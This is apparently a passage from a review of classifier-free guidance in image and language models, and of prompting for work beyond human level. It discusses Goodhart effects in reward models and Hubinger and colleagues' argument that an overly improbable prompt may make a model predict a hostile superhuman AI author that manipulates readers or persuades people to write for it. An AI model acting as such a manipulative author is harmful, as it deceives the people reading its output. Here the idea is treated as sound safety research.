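In practice, guided sampling usually only approximates this density, because the program applies the formula to noisy pictures at every step, and amplifying a noisy density is not the same as adding noise to an amplified one. *What does guidance do?* (2024) discusses simple cases in which the results differ, and *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) shows that two standard samplers differ in theory, although their results often look similar. The shift to $N(w,1)$ is exact, however, when both bell curves have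 a standard deviation of 1.

*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact answer for a harder case. The labelled data form two equal groups, $N(-3,1)$ and $N(3,1)$, while the unlabelled model is $N(0,1)$. At $w = 3$, the amplified density would have peaks at −9 and 9. By the paper's formula, the right-hand group of the sampler's output has a median of about 8.1, and roughly three-quarters of that group is below 9. The sampler therefore exaggerates less than the amplified density would suggest, but its output is still far beyond almost all the labelled data.

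The outcome depends on the shape of the data. Pfrommer and colleagues also describe an earlier proof that, when the data are confined to limited regions, the samples gather at the edge of the labelled region as $w$ rises, instead of where the examples are most common. Such a model would stay within its training data but keep producing the most extreme examples in it.

### What strong guidance does to pictures

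Some guidance clearly helps, because without it diffusion models often produce poor pictures that don't match the prompt well. According to Pfrommer and colleagues, FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real pictures, is lowest at low values of $w$. Inception Score, which partly rewards pictures that a classifier can identify with confidence, keeps rising at higher values. So as $w$ increases, the pictures keep getting easier to recognise as examples of their label after they have stopped getting closer to real pictures.

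Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024) measured the side effects in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*. The table compares ordinary guidance with their remedy, projected guidance. Recall estimates how much of the variety in real pictures a model covers, and saturation is the average colour intensity.

| Generator | $w$ | Recall, ordinary | Recall, projected | Saturation, ordinary | Saturation, projected |
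|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 4 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 10 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 15 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

Under ordinary guidance, saturation kept rising with $w$. Sadat and colleagues traced this to one part of the change that guidance makes. At each step they split the change $\Delta$ into a part parallel to the predicted picture $D$ and a part at right angles to it. The parallel part only multiplies the picture by a constant:

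$$1 + (w-1)\,\frac{\lVert \Delta_{\parallel} \rVert}{\lVert D \rVert}$$

If the parallel part is 5% of the size of the picture, a $w$ of 15 multiplies every value by 1.7. On a scale from −1 to 1, a fairly bright value of 0.6 becomes 1.02, which is above the maximum.

In the example pictures, keeping only the parallel part increased saturation but hardly improved quality, while keeping only the other part improved quality without the garish colour. The researchers therefore shrink or remove the parallel part. They also limit the size of each change and reduce the influence of directions that earlier steps have already followed. The size limit improved FID the most, so colour wasn't the only problem.

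Google's image generator Imagen used an earlier remedy, dynamic thresholding, which brings extreme pixel values back into their allowed range. Sadat and colleagues say it tends to produce pictures that lack detail. It also can't be applied directly to models such as Stable Diffusion, which work on a compressed representation instead of pixels.

*Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) found the same problem with autoguidance, where pictures became oversaturated once $w$ was above about 2. Autoguidance replaces the unlabelled prediction with that of a weaker model, so the formula amplifies the difference between a weak model and a strong one, which seems closer to amplifying quality itself. The parallel part made up 50–60% of the size of the change, and a similar projection raised the usable limit of $w$ to between 2.5 and 3.

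Correcting the colour doesn't fully restore the variety. In an artificial test with eight clusters of points, *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching* (2026) reports that raising $w$ from 1 to 3 cut a measure of the variance within one label from 0.571 to 0.135. A corrected method raised it only to 0.348. Another remedy, CADS, adds random noise to the label to make the pictures more varied. *Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales* (2025) reports that combining CADS with a different form of guidance worked better than either method alone.

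Pfrommer and colleagues could also predict which pictures would become more common, because under their theory guided samples gather around the picture the model makes when it starts from zero instead of random noise. They chose prompts for which the unguided pictures were split almost evenly, for example between a subject facing left and one facing right, and generated 512 pictures at each setting of $w$. As $w$ rose, more pictures matched the predicted type, though some of the others remained even at high settings. This loss of variety brought no benefit, since the direction an animal faces has nothing to do with quality.

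### Judges that prefer exaggerated pictures

Exaggeration is easy to miss when the judge shares the label's biases. *Guidance Matters* (2026) tested several networks that researchers use to predict which pictures people will prefer. For an astronaut on a horse drawn by Stable Diffusion XL, the score from one of these judges, HPS v2, rose steadily with guidance:

| $w$ | 5.5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
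| HPS v2 score | 31.45 | 32.23 | 32.57 | 32.60 |

Over 100 prompts, most of the scoring models rated the pictures higher as $w$ rose from 5.5 to 20, although the researchers considered the pictures at the higher settings visibly worse. The exceptions were PickScore and an aesthetic predictor that takes the picture but not the prompt as input.

The bias can make a new sampling method look better than it is. For each of eight methods, the researchers calculated how far it moved the prediction in the direction of ordinary guidance, then raised ordinary guidance to the same strength. One method, Z-Sampling, beat ordinary guidance at its usual setting in 90% of comparisons judged by HPS v2, but in only 74% at equal strength. The researchers also invented a decoy method that blanks out random words in the prompt to create a weaker prediction. It won 62% of comparisons against ordinary guidance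 at its usual setting and 48% at equal strength.

Projected guidance is designed to make colours more realistic, but at equal strength, HPS v2 scored its pictures above those of ordinary guidance only 20% of the time. The aesthetic predictor scored them higher about half the time. Someone choosing between the methods by HPS v2 would have picked ordinary guidance.

The judges' preference is partly justified, because stronger guidance makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. Stable Diffusion XL scored 55.8% on GenEval at a guidance strength $w$ of 5.5, and between 56.1% and 59.6% at various settings from about 6 to 16. A picture can therefore contain more of the requested objects and still look worse.

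Using human judges doesn't remove the bias. *Guidance Matters* attributes the networks' bias towards strong colour to the people whose choices they learned from. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) found that people choosing from six pictures made from the same prompt tended to favour the most distinctive picture over the one that best matched the prompt. Labels based on such choices therefore reward pictures for standing out.

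### Guidance in text

A language model can use guidance on each word. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, treated the prompt as the label and computed

$$\log \hat{p}(x) = \log p(x) + w\,[\log p(x \mid c) - \log p(x)] + \text{constant}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of the next word $x$ without the prompt $c$. They amplified ordinary prompts and instructions, not quality tags, but the arithmetic would be the same for a tag.

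Suppose that "stunning" has a probability of 1% without a "good" tag and 4% with it, while "clear" has a probability of 10% either way. With the tag but no guidance, "clear" is more likely than "stunning" by 10 to 4. At $w = 3$, the weight of "stunning" is $1 \times 4^3 = 64$ and that of "clear" is still 10. Guidance amplifies only the difference that the tag makes, so it doesn't raise the weight of a word that good and bad writers use equally often, however good the word is.

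In one of the researchers' examples, a chatbot was told to respond enthusiastically to a question about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consulting firm misused Facebook data. The ordinary model gave a sober answer despite the instruction. At $w = 5$, the reply began "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!"

People compared guided and unguided replies to many such instructions. Their preference for how well the guided reply followed the instruction peaked at 75%, when $w$ was 3. Relevance to the user's question didn't suffer at that setting, but it declined when $w$ was 4 or higher.

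Computer code gives a stricter test, because a program either works or fails. These are the results for a small code model on the HumanEval programming problems, sampled at a temperature of 0.2:

| $w$ | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% |
| 1.25 | 11.4% | 18.9% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% |
| 1.75 | 10.3% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 17.6% |

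As guidance increases, the success rate with one attempt barely improves before it falls, and the success rate within 100 attempts falls from the start. Guidance makes the model's attempts more alike, which removes some of the unusual ones that solved hard problems. This would hurt a developer who wanted to sample many outputs and retrain on the best.

Two larger models wrote out their reasoning before answering school mathematics problems from GSM8K. A little guidance raised the share of responses that ended in a properly formed answer and the share that were correct. With strong guidance, the answers were still properly formed, but fewer were correct. This is a clear case of exaggeration, because the responses kept the visible features of a good solution while the reasoning got worse.

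Like a low temperature, guidance makes the model's choices less varied, but it also changes which words rank highest. Its effect depended on the task. At $w = 1.5$, the smallest LLaMA model's accuracy rose from 73.6% to 81.3% at predicting the last word of a passage, but fell from 56.0% to 52.7% on trivia questions.

### Why the markers outrun the quality

All these labels are imperfect measures of quality. Write the label as $L = Q + E$, where $Q$ is true quality and $E$ is everything else that raises the label, such as a fashionable style or a scorer's mistake. If both follow $N(0,1)$ and are independent, then by symmetry each accounts for half of any label on average:

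$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid L = \ell] = \frac{\ell}{2}$$

Images labeled 6 therefore have an average quality of 3, and error accounts for the other 3 points. Similarly, agents asked for a high return and got a lucky gamble.

In this calculation, quality still rises with the label, but at half the rate. One way it could fall is if a marker helps only up to a point. More colour may improve a dull picture, but guidance keeps adding it after the picture is vivid. The model can't learn where the benefit ends from labelled examples within the normal range of colour.

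Quality can also fall because some labels contain huge errors. Suppose that 999 labels in 1,000 have the same error as before, but one in 1,000 has an error with a standard deviation of 10. The average quality for each label is then:

| Label | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality with ordinary errors | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Quality with rare huge errors | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

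Almost every example labeled 4 is good, but nearly all examples labeled 8 are mislabeled, because huge labeling errors are much more common than examples that deserve an 8. A model that learned this relationship perfectly would produce almost average work when asked for an 8.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this for a threshold $t$ that keeps rising:

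$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[Q \mid Q + E \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[Q]$$

However strict the threshold becomes, average quality eventually returns to that of the whole dataset. The theorem has three conditions:

- Quality and error are independent, and quality has a finite average.
- The error is heavy-tailed in a specific sense: when two errors add up to something enormous, it is almost always because one of them is enormous.
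- Extreme quality is sufficiently rarer than extreme error.

The example in the table only imitates a heavy tail, so its average quality would slowly rise again at much higher labels. Kwa and colleagues prove that if extreme errors are rare enough, as they are with a bell curve, average quality rises without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound. The result therefore depends on whether extreme errors or extreme quality is more common.

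The researchers looked for heavy tails in two reward models, networks that score text for training chatbots. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, including those for 16,000 passages written by a chatbot, although one test on random text was ambiguous. This suggests the errors were light-tailed too. But they doubt that quality and error are independent in practice, so neither theorem describes a real scorer exactly.

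A more basic objection is that real labels are bounded. Pony Diffusion's scorer gives ratings from 0 to 1 and a review has at most five stars, so no error can be arbitrarily large. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe in their theorem, but add that a bounded score can still behave like a heavy-tailed one if its range is wide enough.

A milder version of the problem can occur even with a narrow scale. Suppose one image in 1,000 deserves the top mark and a scorer also gives it by mistake to one undeserving image in 1,000. Half the images with the top tag are then mistakes, and a stricter threshold can't remove them because there is no higher mark. A user who has already asked for "score_9" can still strengthen guidance by raising $w$, which amplifies whatever the deserving and undeserving images have in common.

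## Asking a language model for work better than any human's

A user can ask for high quality in ordinary words, even if the training data had no quality tags. To get a brilliant paper, for example, the user can write its title and opening and let the model continue. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues hoped to get human-level and slightly superhuman work, such as research on AI safety, from a model that only predicts text. The user would describe a situation in which people would have produced that work.

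### The argument about requests beyond human level

Their argument depends on five claims:

1. A large language model may work as a predictor of the world. Predicting a text well requires some model of its author, the author's surroundings and the way the text reached the training data.
2. A prompt tells the model only that someone wrote those words. The model infers which circumstances most probably produced them and continues accordingly.
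3. Very good work is evidence about its author. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game most likely came from top human players. By 2022, it almost certainly came from a computer.
4. If a request exceeds anything that a conceivable human society could produce, the model will almost certainly predict an AI author.
5. That AI might be hostile, and even a weak model's guess at what it would write could manipulate the reader.

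Hubinger and colleagues therefore limit their method to what they call the "max human" level, roughly what a group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in about five years. Work at this level is still within human ability, but it could be well above anything in the training data, since no such group has worked on most problems.

The model's own ability sets another limit:

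$$\text{delivered level} \le \min(\text{level of the predicted author},\ \text{level the model can imitate})$$

The researchers expect that a model asked for better work than it can do will often still produce its best, so quality would saturate at the model's own ability. They advise against such requests because a less likely prompt makes an AI author more probable without improving the output. They recommend trying progressively less likely prompts, measuring output quality, and stopping when it no longer improves.

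This reasoning applies only to models that predict text. Developers train most chatbots further with human feedback, and Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether the resulting models still work as predictors.

### A chess game with a 3500 rating in its header

The claim about authors is easiest to check with numbers. A chess game stored as text usually starts with a header that gives the players' names and ratings. Suppose a model learns from $N_a$ games by each type of author $a$, and a share $P(y \mid a)$ of them have the rating $y$ in the header. The probability that a game with that header came from author type $a$ is

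$$P(a \mid y) = \frac{N_a\,P(y \mid a)}{\sum_{a'} N_{a'}\,P(y \mid a')}$$

Suppose a training set contains a million human games and ten thousand engine games. If a human game has a one in ten million chance of carrying a rating of 3500 and an engine game has a one in two chance, the expected numbers of games with that rating are 0.1 human and 5,000 engine. A game with 3500 in its header therefore has a 5,000/5,000.1, or 99.998%, probability of being an engine game, even though human games are a hundred times as common overall.

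The other rows of this table use invented counts from the same collection:

| Rating in the header | Human games | Engine games | Probability of an engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 50,000 | 1 | 0.002% |
| 2700 | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| 2900 | 5 | 200 | 98% |
| 3500 | 0.1 | 5,000 | 99.998% |

In this collection, a rating of 3500 is inside the training range. The likely player changes from a person to a program somewhere between 2700 and 2900, so the model's play could change abruptly there instead of continuing the human trend. Real data can look similar, since Carlson found that chess programs and accounts flagged for breaking the rules supplied most of the raw Lichess games rated above 3000.

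Even if the model correctly infers that an engine is playing, it may not be able to play like one, because it does no search and has only a few thousand engine games to learn from. It might exaggerate, copying an engine's habits without the calculation that makes them work.

Removing the engine games doesn't fix the problem, because a 3500 header must then have some other explanation, such as a typing error. Suppose people typing the headers occasionally enter 3 as the first digit by mistake. If 40,000 games belong to 1500-rated players and 400 to 2500-rated players, about 99% of the 3500 headers will be typing errors for 1500. The best prediction is then ordinary club play. The user would see reversion even though the model had learned what the number means and its prediction was correct given the data.

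Allie and Maia-3 should be less prone to this because their rating labels came from Lichess records, which contain few typing errors and no exaggerated claims of skill.

### "The best paper ever written"

Praise in a prompt is weaker evidence of quality than a rating. A phrase like "the best paper ever written" seldom appears in outstanding papers, but it does appear in advertisements and jokes. Suppose it appears in one of 1,000 outstanding papers and in 100 of ten million other documents. Then only about 1% of the documents containing the phrase are outstanding papers.

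Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. (The alignment problem is how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote an introduction that claimed to present a full solution. Each result is a single sample, and adding the attribution didn't seem to work on a model without that version's extra training. The researchers also point out that the model was predicting an article that claims to solve the problem, which may not be its best attempt at solving it.

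Their remedy is to put more evidence in the prompt, such as technical reviews of the paper, news reports from reliable outlets and signed endorsements from experts. If a detailed review is 50 times as likely for a genuine paper as for a fake, one review raises the odds that the paper is genuine from 1:100 to 1:2, and a second independent review raises them to 25:1. But the reviews are not independent if the whole scene comes from a novel, or if the model treats it as a prompt that someone composed. In that case, the model might continue the prompt and never produce the paper.

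A date can also act as a quality label, since research from 2050 should be better than today's. The researchers removed an example in which a future date seemed to improve GPT-3.5's answer, because further tests left them unconvinced that the effect was real. In a separate test, a GPT-3.5 model often judged newspaper articles to be inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Its judgments were erratic, and it could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. The researchers weakly believe that the model treats text about the future as fiction. They suggest training on text in date order, or tagging every document with its true date and web address, to make prompts with future dates more credible to the model.

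### When the most likely author is an AI

Adding evidence has another limit. Let $q$ be the probability, according to the model, that a hostile and vastly superhuman AI already exists, and let $p$ be the probability that everything in the prompt came about in the ordinary way. If such an AI would certainly fake whatever the prompt describes, then for small $q$

$$P(\text{AI author} \mid \text{prompt}) \approx \frac{q}{q+p}$$

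With $q$ at one in a million, the result depends heavily on how improbable the prompt is:

| Probability of the prompt in the ordinary way | Probability of an AI author |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a prompt less likely than $q$ will usually lead the model to predict what that AI would write. This assumes that the AI would be certain to fake a given scene, which is extreme. If it would do so only 1% of the time, the prompt could be 100 times less likely and carry the same risk.

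A user can try to make an AI author less plausible by describing a world where AI progress has stopped, for example because a disaster destroyed the factories that make computer chips. However, the disaster also makes the prompt less likely. Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data, but the researchers note that a superhuman AI could persuade people to write what it wants. Users also can't safely generate a year of research and feed it back as the start of the next year's work, because a year of research that appears overnight is even less likely than the original request.

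The researchers have little direct evidence that models consider that a text's author might be an AI. After GPT-3.5 wrote a bland article about the future of AI, the researchers added the words "This article was written by", and the model completed the sentence with "an AI writer". They acknowledge that the model's extra training may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

The threat from a hostile author is speculative, but the model's inference about authorship affects the quality of its output even if every AI is harmless. If most polished, confident text on a subject comes from ordinary chatbots, a model asked for such text may imitate a chatbot.

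### Ratings in the headers of real prompts

Acher (2023), in *Debunking the Chessboard*, tested whether the ratings in a header affect how well a language model plays. He used GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model designed to continue text, and had it play 439 games against Stockfish at levels estimated between 1300 and 2000. His main header described a world championship game by Magnus Carlsen, with ratings of 2885 and 2812. The other described a tournament game between players rated 2737 and 2612. These are the model's playing levels, counting every illegal move as a loss:

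| Header ratings | Temperature | Playing level |
|---|---|---|
| 2885 and 2812 | 0 | 1742 |
| 2737 and 2612 | 0 | 1752 |
| 2885 and 2812 | 0.8 | 1519 |

Changing the header made almost no difference, while raising the temperature lowered performance by more than 200 points. Acher concluded that no header works like magic, although including one is a good way to set up the game. He played only 99 games with the lower ratings, so the estimated difference between the headers has a standard error of roughly 45 points, and he could have missed a modest effect.

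Both headers gave ratings near the human maximum, and the model played about 1,000 points below either. If the model was already playing as well as it could, a higher rating in the header couldn't have helped. A result at 3500 would be informative only if a tester also tried ratings of 1000, 1500 and 2000, with the names and all other details unchanged, to find out whether the model uses the rating at all.

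The shortfall is more surprising because, according to OpenAI, the chess games in the training data of a related model, GPT-4, were all by players rated 1800 or higher (quoted in Willison, 2024). Acher told the chat version of GPT-4 that it was a top international grandmaster, and it played at a rating of about 1305. This may be because GPT-4 received the moves as chat messages instead of a normal game record. Acher suspects that the training for chat damaged its chess.

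Format may also explain a popular example, in which the prompt began by telling ChatGPT-3.5 that it was a chess grandmaster. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* reports that with this prompt, the model played at a rating of about 1000 and usually played legally for 20 to 30 moves. In two games without it, the model had failed to produce a legal move by move 8 in one and move 14 in the other. But the successful prompt also repeated the full record of the game at every turn, and the post's author thinks this was what helped, because it looked more like the chess records in the training data.

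The moves can outweigh anything in the header. A commenter on that post beat a GPT chess program by marching his king up the board for no reason. The program responded by advancing its own king and was checkmated on move 9. Suppose a header makes a serious game 1,000 times as probable as a joke, but each pointless king move is ten times as probable in a joke. After four such moves, the odds are 10 to 1 that the game is a joke, and a good predictor should predict moves typical of one.

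### Telling a chatbot that it is an expert

An expert persona is a claim of skill in ordinary words, such as "You are an expert mathematician". Tests of personas show whether chatbots respond reliably to such a claim, although the testers don't ask for superhuman work.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested 12 personas on six models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest version of the persona and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that the persona makes the model focus on following instructions, and that this makes it worse at recalling facts.

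Personas had mixed effects on open-ended tasks, which another language model scored out of 10. Scores rose by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering, but fell by 0.65 for coding and 0.10 for mathematics. According to Hu and colleagues, the science persona raised scores by leading the model to use a structured format that the judge preferred, not by adding knowledge. In one mathematics example, the model without a persona correctly calculated the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice and scored 9, but with the mathematician persona it miscounted the outcomes and scored 1.5. Exaggeration would produce better presentation and worse answers, but here the two effects came from different tasks.

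Two of the models were trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. Every persona improved their scores on reasoning, coding and science, and an expert persona matched to the task helped no more than a random one. The researchers attribute the gain to the longer prompt.

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, found more positive results for accuracy. Expert personas usually improved performance or made no significant difference, but irrelevant details in the persona could lower it by almost 30 percentage points. They also varied the persona's level of education and specialisation, which is closer to moving a label up a scale. Higher levels sometimes helped, but the effects were often inconsistent or negligible. If raising the persona's education doesn't reliably improve answers within the human range, there is little reason to expect steady improvement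 from asking for a level beyond it.

A chatbot may have little to gain from a persona because its developers have already trained it to give good answers. A model without that training might respond more strongly to a persona, since it would otherwise predict an average author. Researchers also need to judge the answers by more than their presentation. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) compares answers to the same task with and without a persona, checking for both greater depth and unsupported details about the real world.

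### Whether a model could continue the trend

One hope is that a model trained on work by beginners, students and experts could learn what makes work better and take it a step further. Hubinger and colleagues partly share this hope, since they think developers could train models to predict future research. As a proof of concept, they cite models similar to GPT-2 that forecast world events, though much worse than groups of human experts did. Other experiments suggest that models can take small steps beyond their data. Networks often continue a numerical trend just past the training range, and the models that Abreu and colleagues trained could sometimes combine facts that no single expert knew.

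The opposing view is that training doesn't reward a model for exceeding human skill, because the model learns only to match what people wrote. If a request matches no human author, a good predictor may treat an error, a joke or an AI as a more probable explanation of the words than a person of unprecedented skill. The experiments with Allie and AlphaStar also suggest that an imitator may perform below the skill level requested, even when that level is within the human range.

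These views conflict less if the prompt describes better circumstances instead of a higher level of skill. The prompt "A hundred mathematicians worked on this for five years and checked each other's proofs" combines familiar elements, and a model could in principle reason about what they would find. A rating of 3500 gives it no such process to follow. But the model would have to do much of the mathematicians' work itself, so its own ability would still limit the result.

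Working step by step could raise that limit. Hubinger and colleagues argue that prompts for step-by-step reasoning help partly because they make a good reasoner the likely author and partly because they give the model more computation. The extra computation resembles the search that closed Allie's gap at 2500. Attributing the whole gain in a test to the prompt's description of the author would therefore be misleading.

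A fairer test would vary the date in the prompt. A developer could train a model only on documents written before 2015, each labeled with its true date, then ask it for papers dated 2014, 2017 and 2020 on a problem that researchers solved in 2018. The developer would keep the amount of reasoning and the temperature the same, and experts who couldn't see the dates would check the proposed solutions. If later dates led to correct solutions more often, and not just to more references to imaginary discoveries, the model would be extrapolating.
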